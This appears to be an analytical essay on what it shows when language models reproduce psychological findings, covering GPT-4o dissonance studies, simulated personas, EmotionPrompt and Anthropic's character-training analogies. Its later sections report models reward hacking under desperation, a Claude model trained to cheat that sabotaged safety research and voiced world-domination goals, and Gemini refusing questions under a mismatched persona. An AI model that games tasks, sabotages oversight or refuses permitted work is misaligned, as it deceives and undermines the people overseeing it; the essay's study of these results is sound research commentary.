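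Contrary to the prediction, ratings moved further in the direction of the essay when the prompt offered a choice. The choice prompt also raised ratings of Putin slightly after the essay on the normal distribution. With that general increase subtracted, choice added about 0.29 to the effect of a positive essay and 0.27 to the effect of a negative one. Without the subtraction, the effect sizes misleadingly make choice look about four times as important for positive essays as for negative ones.

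About three-quarters of the change in ratings appeared even when the model had no choice. When the prompt demanded the essay, a positive one raised the average rating by 0.95 and a negative one lowered it by 0.81. When the model had a choice, the figures were 1.24 and 1.09.

The choice effect is fairly solid for this model. The study was preregistered, and choice significantly changed the essays' influence in both directions, whether the researchers used the numerical ratings, the verbal answers or both. The choice prompt might also have led to better essays, which could have had more influence, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on four measures of quality and positivity. Adjusting for those ratings barely changed the result.

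Lehr and colleagues describe the effects as far larger than those in people, but the comparison doesn't mean much. People arrive at a laboratory with different opinions, so their scores vary a lot. Ratings from repeated conversations with one model about one politician probably vary much less, and the same shift in ratings would produce a larger Cohen's d when the spread is smaller.

### From a choice effect to a self

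Lehr and colleagues argue from the choice effect that GPT-4o has "kernels" of a humanlike drive toward consistency and that it has a functional analog of the human sense of self. They explicitly do not claim that the model is conscious or has free will. They describe the behavior as a kind of mimicry and say nobody knows how closely it reflects the causes of attitude change in people.

They argue for a self in GPT-4o by comparing it with people. In the theories they discuss, choice matters because a person who chose to write something has to reconcile it with "my attitude" or "my belief". Choice also mattered for GPT-4o, so they conclude that something in the model must serve as a similar point of reference.

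This requires choice to affect people as the theories say it does. In their January 2025 preprint, Lehr and colleagues call attitude change after such an essay "well-replicated" and state that these shifts in people "are stronger – or only occur" when people believe they acted willingly. In the 39 laboratories, attitudes did change slightly after the essay, but choice made no detectable difference.

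The preprint's main text never mentions the failed replication. The preprint does cite, on the role of choice, a paper by Pauer and colleagues that reanalyzed the replication's data to defend the classic effect. Eddie Harmon-Jones, who worked on the GPT-4o study, also cowrote one of the 2024 commentaries, so at least one member of the team knew about the dispute. He may sincerely think the replication was flawed. But readers needed to know that the largest study of the effect did not find it, because the argument about selfhood depends on that effect.

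The omission also affects how humanlike GPT-4o appears. Lehr and colleagues call it "atypical in studies of humans" that the model's ratings changed so much without a choice, but in the 39-laboratory study, people told to write the essay changed just as much as people who had agreed to. That study did not find the choice effect, which Lehr and colleagues treat as the most humanlike part of their results, so GPT-4o's behavior was closer to textbook descriptions of people than to the behavior of the study's participants.

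That may not be a coincidence, since a model trained on a vast amount of text has probably processed many descriptions of dissonance experiments. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), Lehr says that dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language" the way biases about groups are. Even if that is true of everyday language, textbooks and research papers state the predicted result outright.

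### The dispute over context windows

Lehr and colleagues later published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with "cognitive dissonance" in the title instead of the preprint's "cognitive consistency". Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) raised two objections in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a letter to the same journal.

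Everything a model writes in a conversation depends on the text in its context window, including the words "freely choose". A stronger response to those words is therefore also a context-window effect, so it makes no sense to treat the context window as a rival explanation. Cummins and colleagues add that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can alter a model's output dramatically, which can be explained without a sense of self.

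This is mostly right, but Lehr and colleagues were considering a narrower idea, that the positive or negative tone of an essay carries over into later answers. Their second study is evidence that tone isn't the whole explanation, since the choice effect remained after they adjusted for how positive the essays were. The rest of the explanation need not be a self, because the two prompts differed in more than choice. One requested the essay and gave a reason, while the other ordered it. A prompt that ordered the essay but also gave the reason would help to show whether offering a choice mattered at all.

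The other objection is that dissonance depends on people's own actions, so the effect should appear only if the model wrote the essay. Cummins and colleagues repeated the first GPT-4o study three times, and in some conversations they put the essay in the user's message instead. They used the ordinary chat interface, OpenAI's interface for programmers, and a single block of text with labels showing who had supposedly written each part. In all three versions, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted toward the essay's position, whether the essay was presented as the model's or the user's.

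These experiments are good evidence that the basic shift does not require anything like dissonance. Reading a one-sided essay can also change a person's mind without any conflict between their beliefs and actions. However, Cummins and colleagues varied the essay's tone and author, but not choice. Their experiments can account for the first study by Lehr and colleagues and for most of the shift in the second. They do not explain why the choice prompt increased the shift, so the letter's title is stronger than its evidence.

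Lehr and colleagues replied in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had described the model as mimicking dissonance and had never called it sentient. They denied treating it as human and presented new data, which they say invalidate the letter's claim about the evidence. Lehr had already accepted in the Harvard Gazette that positive text about Putin would make later text more positive, but he argued that this doesn't explain why the effects were larger when the model was given a choice. He is right if he means that the essay's tone alone can't explain the difference.

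An experiment that varied both choice and authorship would separate the two positions better than one that varied either alone. If the choice prompt increased the shift even when the user supplied the essay, the increase would not come from the model treating the essay as its own act. If the prompt worked only when the model had written the essay, the idea of a functional self would become more plausible, though other explanations would still be possible.

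### Which conclusion survives

The finding about GPT-4o's behavior would hold even if every dissonance experiment on people turned out to be wrong. After writing a one-sided essay about Putin, the model rated him in line with the essay, even though the prompt told it to ignore what it had written. The shift was larger when the prompt offered a choice. Cummins and colleagues independently reproduced the effect of the essay, but not the effect of choice.

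Given this finding, someone who asks a model for a one-sided essay and then wants a balanced opinion should probably start a new conversation. The two studies tested one model on one politician, so it is unclear how far the finding extends.

The present evidence doesn't support inferring humanlike selfhood from that behavior. Lehr and colleagues needed the model to share a pattern with people, so that an explanation of the human pattern could also apply to the model. But people may not show the pattern. If choice doesn't reliably change how far people's attitudes move, then a model that responds strongly to choice differs from people in that respect, and there is no resemblance for theories of the human self to explain. More data from GPT-4o can't fix this, because the doubtful premise is about people.

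GPT-4o could still have a functional analog of a self, and other experiments might provide evidence for one. A better human experiment could also supply the missing premise. Its low-choice group would have to feel unable to refuse, which is hard to achieve when ethics rules require researchers to let people leave. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, it would need about 400 people in each group, roughly 30 times as many as the typical study of this kind.

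## What it shows when a language model reproduces a human finding

A language model can reproduce a human result for several reasons, only one of which is that something in the model works as it does in people. The dispute over GPT-4o and cognitive dissonance was partly about which reason applied. The question matters beyond that study because researchers have run many human experiments on models instead. Companies including Ipsos and Qualtrics also market simulated survey respondents (Cummins, 2025, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*).

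### Four explanations and how to test them

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the published study | Run a new, unpublished experiment on both people and the model | The model no longer matches people |
| The model imitates what people write about behavior | Choose cases where popular belief and actual behavior differ | The model follows the belief |
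| Earlier text steers later text | Keep the text but remove what is supposed to cause the effect in people | The effect remains |
| The model has a process that works like the human one | Vary the conditions that strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect in people | The model's results change in the same way, even in new cases |

When a language model reproduces a human finding, the simplest explanation is recall, since its training text probably includes the published result. Changing the names and numbers in a famous experiment is a weak test of this, because the model may still respond to the resemblance to the original. A new experiment is a much better test, as long as researchers run it on people too.

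Even a model that never processed the study has processed a lot of text about how people behave. If a researcher asks it to play a tired shopper, it can draw on many descriptions of tired shoppers. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, support simulating human subjects but warn that text from the internet reflects what people say there, not what they do in the real world. To detect imitation, a researcher can test the model on a well-established finding that most people would guess wrong. If the model gives the popular answer, it is reproducing a common belief about how people behave.

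Cummins describes a 2025 study in which Schröder and colleagues made small edits to moral scenarios that changed their meaning but left most of the words alone. People changed their judgments, while the models gave nearly the same ratings as before. The models had apparently responded to the familiar scenario and missed what had changed. This is consistent with recall or imitation, but hard to reconcile with a humanlike process of moral judgment.

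Sometimes the text in the context window is enough to explain why a model reproduces a human finding. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that the one-line system prompt "You are very emotional" greatly changed the emotional style of replies from two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B. The prompt explains this change without a theory of moods. To test whether the text alone produces a result, researchers can keep the text the same and change only what matters to the psychological explanation. Critics of the GPT-4o study did this by presenting the essay about Putin as the user's work.

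A shared process is the hardest explanation to establish. Anthis and colleagues use "alienness" for cases in which a model matches human behavior on the surface but produces it through a nonhuman process. For example, studies of personality questionnaires found that models reproduced the broad patterns but matched people poorly on individual questions. Arithmetic is a clearer case, because some models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that a model adds the way people do. Strong evidence for a shared process would include the model failing where people fail as well as succeeding where they succeed. Researchers could also alter the internal signals thought to produce the effect and check whether the effect changes.

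These explanations can all be true at once. A model might recall part of a study, fill in the rest from popular belief, and also respond to the tone of the prompt.

### A claim can be false of people and true of a model

A popular claim about people appears in a lot of text whether or not it is true. Suppose a researcher asks a model to play a student who has just read a list of words about old age and to describe the student walking down a hallway. The model may well describe a slow walk, because both the stereotype and the famous experiment appear in what people have written. When researchers in Brussels timed real students with infrared sensors, their first experiment found no such slowing. The simulation would then be a much better guide to what people believe about priming than to its actual effects.

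Models can also respond strongly to cues that barely affect people. When someone reads a stray sentence in a laboratory, a lifetime of habits and plans still shapes how they respond. For a model, the same sentence may be a large share of the text in its context window.

A failed replication in people removes one reason to expect an intervention to work in a model, but it does not prove that the intervention will fail there. For example, recalling the Ten Commandments did not reduce cheating in a large replication, but a line about honesty in a system prompt could still change what a model writes.

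### Simulating 133 marketing findings

Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas*, repeated 45 experiments from 14 *Journal of Marketing* papers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of people. The experiments tested responses to media messages such as advertisements and packaging. For each original participant, the researchers' software had the model play a persona, such as a 45-year-old woman with 20 years of management experience in manufacturing, then gave it the original materials and questions. The researchers generated 19,447 personas in total.

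The researchers tested 133 findings. Of these, 111 were main effects, in which one factor changes the outcome, such as a simple package making a product seem purer. The other 22 were interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. They counted a significant finding as reproduced if the simulation also gave a significant result in the same direction, and a nonsignificant finding as reproduced if the simulation's result was also nonsignificant.

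| Original findings | Number | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 111 | 84 (76%) |
| Interactions | 22 | 6 (27%) |
| All, by original p-value: | | |
| Below 0.001 | 65 | 54 (83%) |
| 0.001 to 0.05 | 37 | 21 (57%) |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| Above 0.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) |

Yeykelis and colleagues compare the 76% with the lower success rates of replications in people and conclude that AI personas do at least as well, and perhaps better. But a replication with people tests whether a published effect is real, while the 76% measures how often the personas reproduced published effects. If half the effects in a field are false, an accurate simulation of people should fail to reproduce that half. A model that reproduced every published effect would score 100% but couldn't help researchers identify the false ones.

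The last row of the table is the most troubling, because the simulation produced a significant effect in 14 of the 24 cases (58%) where the original study had found nothing close to significant. It did the same for 75 of the 102 findings (74%) that were significant in people. If those rates held generally, someone who gives a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true should raise that to only about 56% after a positive simulation. This is a rough estimate, because the numbers are small and some of the original studies may have missed real effects. Yeykelis and colleagues also warn that models may produce spurious findings when the original study found no effect.

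The researchers also tried to rule out recall. The model reported no knowledge of the papers, but a model's statements about its own training are poor evidence. For five of the papers, they also asked ten personas to pick a verbatim passage from four options. All ten picked the same wrong passage for four of the papers, and three picked the right one for the fifth. Because the same model answered as all ten personas, this is closer to five independent answers than to 50. A model that can't recognize an exact sentence may still have been trained on the abstract or a news story about the result. The papers came out between January 2023 and May 2024, and the model version dates from June 2024, so its training text could have included many of them.

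A language model is less likely to be recalling a published result when the experiment has been changed, and Yeykelis and colleagues tested 20 new versions of one experiment. In the original, 102 people tended to prefer whichever of two cameras a university had helped to develop. When the researchers changed the model's personas, the preference persisted for photography experts but not for people aged 18 to 22, people aged 65 to 80 or people from the rural Deep South. When they changed the product, the preference appeared for tax software and espresso machines but not for washing machines or skin balm.

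These new versions are the right kind of test, but nobody ran them on people, so we cannot tell whether the model was right. The researchers suggest that older people may have worried about operating a complex camera. That is plausible, but many of the moderators that later failed in priming research were plausible too.

### Predicting which findings replicate

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated answers could be used to distinguish findings that replicate from those that don't. They took 14 experiments from the Many Labs 2 project, of which 9 had replicated in people and 5 had not. They generated 1,000 responses for each setup, using GPT-4o and three much smaller models with public weights. If the responses showed the original effect, they counted that as a prediction that the finding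 would replicate.

The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. They judged the predictions by precision, the share of predicted replications that were correct, and recall, the share of real replications that the model identified. The F1 score combines the two:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

The table shows each model's best result among the settings that left at least ten usable studies. The last row is a comparison that uses no model.

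| Prediction method | Temperature | Usable studies | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 11 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.0 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Predict that everything replicates | – | 14 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

An F1 of 0.77 is slightly below the 0.78 that someone would score by predicting that all 14 findings would replicate. Mistral's scores imply that it was right about 8 of its 11 studies, and the blanket prediction would have been right about 7 of them. Mistral and Qwen both reached 0.80 at the highest temperature, but on only five studies, because so much of the output was unusable.

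High precision isn't very impressive here, because a method that nearly always predicts failure will rarely predict success for a finding that doesn't replicate. At low temperatures, a model often gave almost the same answer every time, so the researchers couldn't calculate an effect and counted these cases as predicted failures. Llama at its lowest temperature had perfect precision but identified only 13% of the findings that replicated.

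Low variation also inflated the effect sizes, as it may have done in the GPT-4o study. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects were larger than 4 and the largest was 21.6, whereas no effect in Many Labs 2 was larger than 2. Three effects were significant in one direction at one temperature and in the opposite direction at another.

Recall could also explain some of the correct predictions, because the Many Labs 2 results had been public since 2018. Saynova and colleagues propose their method only as a way to choose which studies to retest with people, and they say it needs a larger sample. That is a sensible use, but 14 studies are too few to establish that the method works.

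Other simulations have done better. Cummins reports that Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to estimate 476 treatment effects from 70 survey experiments. The estimates correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as human forecasts on average, though they tended to be too large. Predictions that good can be useful however GPT-4 produces them, but they would not show that it arrives at its answers as people do.

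### EmotionPrompt

Other researchers used theories about people to write better instructions for models. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, EmotionPrompt, which adds an emotional sentence to the end of an ordinary request.

Li and colleagues derived 11 such additions from three bodies of psychological research. Work on self-monitoring, the way people adjust their behavior to the situation and to others' reactions, inspired phrases such as "This is very important to my career". Social cognitive theory holds that people who believe in their own abilities set harder goals and persist longer, so some phrases expressed confidence in the model. Research on emotion regulation suggests that people cope better when they reconsider a difficulty, so other phrases asked the model to take another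 look.

Each of these theories explains an effect through something people do, such as trying harder or worrying about what others think. Li and colleagues measured six models' scores on 45 tasks and reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction, a set of simpler tasks, and 115% on harder tasks from BIG-Bench. They concluded that language models possess emotional intelligence, but they did not test whether the models do anything comparable to what the theories describe.

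Their own averages give a very different impression. On BIG-Bench, random guessing scores 0 and a human expert scores 100.

| Tasks, without worked examples | Original prompt | Average of the emotional prompts | Best emotional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| BIG-Bench | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

The average emotional prompt raised the BIG-Bench score by less than half a point out of 100, a relative gain of about 4%. The best prompt gained only 17%. On Instruction Induction without worked examples, three of the six models, including GPT-4, scored lower on average with the emotional prompts than without them.

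Reporting the best of 11 prompts makes it look as if prompting helps even when it doesn't. If the prompts did nothing and their scores varied only by chance, the best score would still average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. To show that the top-scoring prompt was better, Li and colleagues would have needed to choose it on one set of tasks and test it on another.

They also asked 106 people to judge GPT-4's answers to open-ended requests and reported a 10.9% average improvement in performance, truthfulness and responsibility. Most later tests measured accuracy on questions with known answers, so they have little bearing on that claim.

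In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) spotted the problem with the 115% figure and calculated an average gain of 4.42%. They then retested EmotionPrompt and four other techniques on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They selected 750 sound questions by hand, 150 from each of five benchmarks, because many standard test questions are badly written or have wrong answers.

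| Technique | What it adds | Result of the retest |
|---|---|---|
| EmotionPrompt | One of the emotional phrases, chosen at random | 1% improvement, not significant |
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | No average improvement |
| Expert prompting | An instruction to answer as an expert | 1% improvement, not significant |
| Sandbagging | A description of a very educated or very uneducated user | 1% decline for both, not significant |
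| Re-reading | The same question again | Significant improvement for the two Llama 3 models only |

Unlike the others, sandbagging isn't a way to improve answers. Earlier researchers had reported that models gave worse answers to users who seemed uneducated, but the retest found no such difference.

These were conceptual replications, with new questions and mostly newer models, so they can't show that the original results were flukes. In the original research, "Let's think step by step" improved the performance of older models by about 36% on average. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that developers have since trained models to reason this way without being asked, in which case adding the phrase would no longer help. The retest also had limited statistical power for any single model and benchmark. With 150 questions, even a gain of 8.7 percentage points for the smaller Llama model was not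 significant.

### Threats, tips, emotions and experts on newer models

Google cofounder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested that idea, along with promises of money and the phrase about the user's career. They gave five models 198 very hard science questions and 100 engineering questions, and ran each question 25 times with every prompt. One prompt threatened to kick a puppy, and another offered a trillion-dollar tip.

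Overall, neither threats nor tips meaningfully changed the models' scores. The exceptions had no obvious pattern. A story about needing money for a mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost 10 points but did not notably improve any other model's score. A forwarded email that threatened to shut the model down lowered the scores of two Gemini models because they responded to the email instead of the question.

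Meincke and colleagues compared eight prompts with the ordinary prompt on five models, which made 40 comparisons for each set of questions. Chance alone should make about two of the 40 significant. They found five on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, so some of the effects are probably real, but they are too specific to individual models to support a general rule.

On individual questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35. These swings are weaker evidence than they seem because chance alone can produce large differences. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts will differ by 28 points or more about 5% of the time, and this study made thousands of such comparisons.

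Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. The main tests used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. They were larger on questions about social situations, where a user's feelings are more likely to seem relevant, but the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. On medical questions, saying the user was "extremely" angry or afraid had little more effect than saying the user was angry or afraid, and sentences written by people gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o.

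Across four models, adding an emotional sentence before grade-school math problems never changed accuracy by more than 1.8 points. When the researchers used the surprise version and also paraphrased the problem, accuracy fell by 6.6 to 7.8 points. A paraphrase can accidentally make a problem harder or less clear, so this drop doesn't prove that models are fragile. But anyone who rewrites a prompt to sound more emotional may change the score for reasons unrelated to emotion.

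Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose one of the six emotions for each question. It matched or beat the average of the fixed emotions on all five benchmarks, and they conclude that emotion carries a weak but usable signal. A fairer comparison would let the program choose among six unemotional sentences. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from choosing among several versions of a prompt.

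Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, report that positive emotional prompts made answers more accurate and less toxic, but also more sycophantic. The gain in accuracy conflicts with the larger tests. The sycophancy result is easier to believe, and those tests could miss such a change because a model can keep its score on multiple-choice questions and still become more flattering in conversation.

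Expert personas have worked no better than emotional appeals. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models descriptions such as a world-class expert in physics and tested them on 498 hard questions. The descriptions did not reliably improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the main exception, gaining up to about 9 points on one set of questions, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve. When given expertise in a field that didn't match the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer.

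The standard prompt in these tests already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured what an expert persona adds to that description. This may have hidden part of any benefit. Lennart Meincke, who worked on the study, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn’t Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people expected personas to help a lot when language models first came out, but that "it matters less today". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often still recommend personas in their guidance.

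Personas of ignorance had more effect. Telling a model that it was a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese often lowered its accuracy, and on one model so did calling it a layperson or a young child. However, the young-child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the science questions by almost 10 points. In people, imagining life as a soccer hooligan instead of a professor made almost no difference to trivia scores. The model's response differs from the human priming effect because the model received a description of a character and produced answers to fit, as an actor would. Still, it shows that a model can respond strongly to a cue whose nearest human equivalent had almost no effect.

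These tests don't establish how current models behave. The newest models tested date from 2025, and results that did not carry over from one version of Gemini to the next may not carry over to later models either.

### Flexible analysis in studies of models

Researchers who study models have even more freedom than those who study people, and using it costs them much less. Yeykelis and colleagues spent tens of dollars and a few hours on nearly 20,000 personas. A researcher can therefore try dozens of prompts in a morning and report the one that worked, without thinking of the others as failed experiments. Preregistering the final run would not correct for that selection if the preregistration left out the earlier attempts.

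Cummins measured how much such choices can matter. He tried to reproduce 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires using 252 combinations of settings. The combinations varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the questions came together or separately. The results differed widely, and settings that did well on one measure, such as ranking people correctly, often did badly on another, such as matching the spread of their answers.

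He then reanalyzed a study published in 2023 using 66 alternative combinations of settings. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. With the same human data, a researcher could choose defensible settings to argue either that simulated people closely resemble real ones or that they hardly resemble them at all.

Researchers also choose how to score a model's answers. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that the standard for passing a question strongly affected how well a model appeared to do. Suppose a model answers each question correctly in 15 of 25 attempts. Its average accuracy is 60%, but it scores 100% if most attempts must be correct to pass a question and 0% if all of them must be. They also found that being polite to a model sometimes helped its performance and sometimes hurt it, so a study with few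 questions could easily support either conclusion.

Researchers also have to classify each answer. Vaugrante and colleagues found that simple text-matching rules often misclassified answers, and that models used as judges also made mistakes. Under one common measure, a long correct answer could count as wrong because it contained many more words than the answer key. A prompt that makes a model more concise may therefore raise its score without helping it solve more problems.

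Large samples protect less against overgeneralizing in studies of language models than in psychology. When 40 laboratories test thousands of people, the result covers many individuals, experimenters and places. Ten thousand conversations with one model and one prompt give a very precise result for that combination, but little information about a different wording or the next version of the model. To support a general claim, researchers have to vary the prompts and models as well as repeat the conversations.

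Close replication can also become impossible. Companies update their models, sometimes without saying what has changed, and eventually withdraw them. If a retest fails, the first result may have been a fluke, or the model may have changed since. Psychologists who doubt a result can at least recruit more people, but researchers can't retest a withdrawn model unless its developer has released the weights.

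## Human analogies in character training, and direct tests in models

Anthropic often compares its Claude models with people when it explains how it wants the models to behave. Most of the comparisons below are everyday observations, such as that anxious people make worse decisions, and none relies on research into behavioral priming or ego depletion. An everyday observation has no original study that could fail to replicate, but it can still be wrong about people, or true of people but not of a model. A few recent experiments test models directly, without relying on claims about people. Researchers train a model to describe itself in a certain way and then measure what else changes.

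### Security, anxiety and imposed values

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Anthropic's reason for using human terms in the constitution is that a model trained on human text will probably reason with human concepts. This is a claim about models and doesn't depend on any particular finding about people.

Much of the psychological language concerns security. Anthropic wants Claude to have "a settled, secure sense of its own identity", so that hard questions or attempts at manipulation don't destabilize it. Anthropic wants this security to come from Claude's relationship with its own values, because nobody can offer it certainty about whether it is conscious. Anthropic also expects a stable identity to accompany good traits in general, but cites no evidence for this. There is some reason to doubt it, because the researchers who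 built an open version of character training used it to produce a malevolent persona as well as a caring one, and a malevolent character could presumably be stable too.

Anthropic uses a human analogy to explain why psychological security matters for Claude. It argues that a person who is anxious about failing often behaves worse than someone self-assured, because fear distorts judgment. Anthropic cites no experiment here and treats the point as common sense.

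Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners, contains some related evidence. Researchers tracked patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotion words such as "desperate" and "frustrated". In one case, they asked the model to prove an inequality that can't be proved, and the "desperate" signal rose as attempts failed and dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case. In another, a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row, and the same signal rose gradually as the model tried stranger and stranger workarounds. These signals sometimes rose before the model did something undesirable, such as reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task to get credit without doing the work).

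This fits the comparison with an anxious person but doesn't establish it. An impossible task produces repeated failure and also leaves cheating as the only way to succeed, so the signal could come before the cheating without causing it. To show that the signal causes cheating, researchers have to raise or lower it while keeping the task the same.

Near the end of the constitution, Anthropic argues that values "merely imposed on us by others seem likely to be brittle", while values that someone has examined and endorsed are more robust. This is one reason it gives for explaining its rules to Claude instead of just issuing them. Here "us" means people, and the claim again rests on common sense. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model toward the same values, explaining the values to only one, and then putting both under the same pressure.

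Anthropic also warns that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might come to see itself as "the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about the user. This resembles the self-perception account of the cheating study, in which people take a cue about who they are and act to match it. But Anthropic presents the warning as its current understanding of what narrow training does to Claude, which researchers can test without settling whether the self-perception account holds for people.

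### The child who plays a bully

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) also propose a theory of why narrow training can have such broad effects. They argue that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that later training refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. They credit several earlier writers with the general idea.

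Under the theory, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

This would explain a strange result from 2025. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Anthropic's post *The persona selection model* reports a similar result: after Claude was trained to cheat on coding tasks, it sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. On this account, the model inferred from its training that the Assistant was the sort of character who cheats, and such a character may well be malicious in other ways.

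The remedy was to explicitly request the cheating in the training prompts. The model still learned to cheat but no longer expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

The reasoning works like updating odds on new evidence:

**New odds that the Assistant is malicious = old odds × (chance that a malicious character would give this reply ÷ chance that an honest one would)**

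Suppose a malicious programmer would put a security flaw in 50% of programs and an honest one would leave a flaw in 1%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the user asked for a flawed program, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers might supply it 90% of the time, and the odds would stay the same. These numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally calculate odds, but the example illustrates how the same code could have very different effects depending on the request.

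The school play analogy illustrates a result that researchers had already observed in models. Anthropic cites no study of children, and the theory would be just as strong if playing bullies on stage turned out to make children crueler. Using a human analogy this way is much safer than making a design choice that depends on the claim about humans being true.

It is less certain that the theory is the right explanation. If every flawed program in the training data follows a request for one, the model may just learn to write flawed code when asked. Its other behavior would then be unlikely to change, whatever the training implied about the Assistant's character. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using prompts that give an innocent reason for the flawed code without requesting it, such as saying that the programmer is a beginner.

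Other evidence supports the theory more directly. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, yet the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. So a description alone can change a model's behavior, as people hope it will when they train a model on statements that it is honest. But answering in German is much simpler than being honest, and easier to check.

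Marks and colleagues also cite work on internal signals that are strongly active when a model processes text about people being secretive or sycophantic. When researchers added those signals artificially, the Assistant became secretive or sycophantic too. This suggests that the model uses some of the same machinery for the Assistant as for human characters.

Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but not that it is complete. The characters come from pretraining, so the theory may become less accurate as developers do more training afterward. That later training might also give a model goals that don't belong to any character.

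### Whether directly instilled traits are less robust

Mythos Preview drew a human analogy itself during three long interviews with Anthropic's researchers, who gave it internal documents about its development, technical papers and a draft of the system card. One concern it consistently ranked highly was that character training instills traits such as emotional security and resilience directly. It said that people normally develop these traits by reflecting and deliberating on real events, so its own versions might be less robust.

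A public health physician long interested in developmental psychology objected that this gets human development wrong. Children are born with a temperament and build much of their emotional security through repeated interactions with responsive caregivers in a safe environment. Adults can develop such traits through reflection, but that isn't the usual or most efficient way. The physician added that telling a child "you are resilient" doesn't make the child resilient, though it can help reassure a child who really is safe.

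The physician draws on attachment theory, which is research on children's bonds with their caregivers, while the model gives no source for its claim. If the physician is right, conscious reflection is a poor standard for judging a model's training, but that doesn't show whether Claude's traits are robust. In the version of character training that Anthropic described in 2024, the model wrote and ranked many replies in addition to being told what it is like. That might seem closer to repeated experience, but nobody knows whether the resemblance matters.

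The model's answer is also weak evidence about its own traits. It closely matches the constitution's argument that imposed values are brittle, and Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so the model may have been repeating it. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, conducted 259 interviews with two earlier versions of Mythos Preview and found that the model's statements about itself closely reflected the constitution's section on Claude's nature. When Anthropic traced the model's frequent expressions of uncertainty about its experiences to its training data, it often found character-training material on that subject.

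The model's self-reports can also be a poor guide to its behavior. Eleos found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it would choose. Its reports tended to favor creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose these over concrete and simple ones.

Tests of behavior under pressure are more useful. Anthropic had another model play users who abused Claude, criticized its failures or were in distress, with 30 conversations of each kind. The older Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 expressed increasing distress as criticism continued, but Mythos Preview and other recent models generally did not. This is some evidence that the newer models are steadier in conversation. It can't show whether traits instilled another way would be even steadier, because the models differ in far more than their character training.

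### Anthropic's warnings about human concepts

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic warns against taking comparisons between Claude and humans too far. It encourages Claude to ask what memory and continuity mean for something like itself, without assuming its experience must be like a person's. It notes that Claude can lack lasting memory and run as many instances at once. It adds that if Claude "ported over humanlike anxieties about self-continuity or failure" without checking whether they apply, something like existential dread might drive its choices.

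Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant character from the language model that produces it. They think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as it does for a character in a story, but they are wary of attributing either to the model itself.

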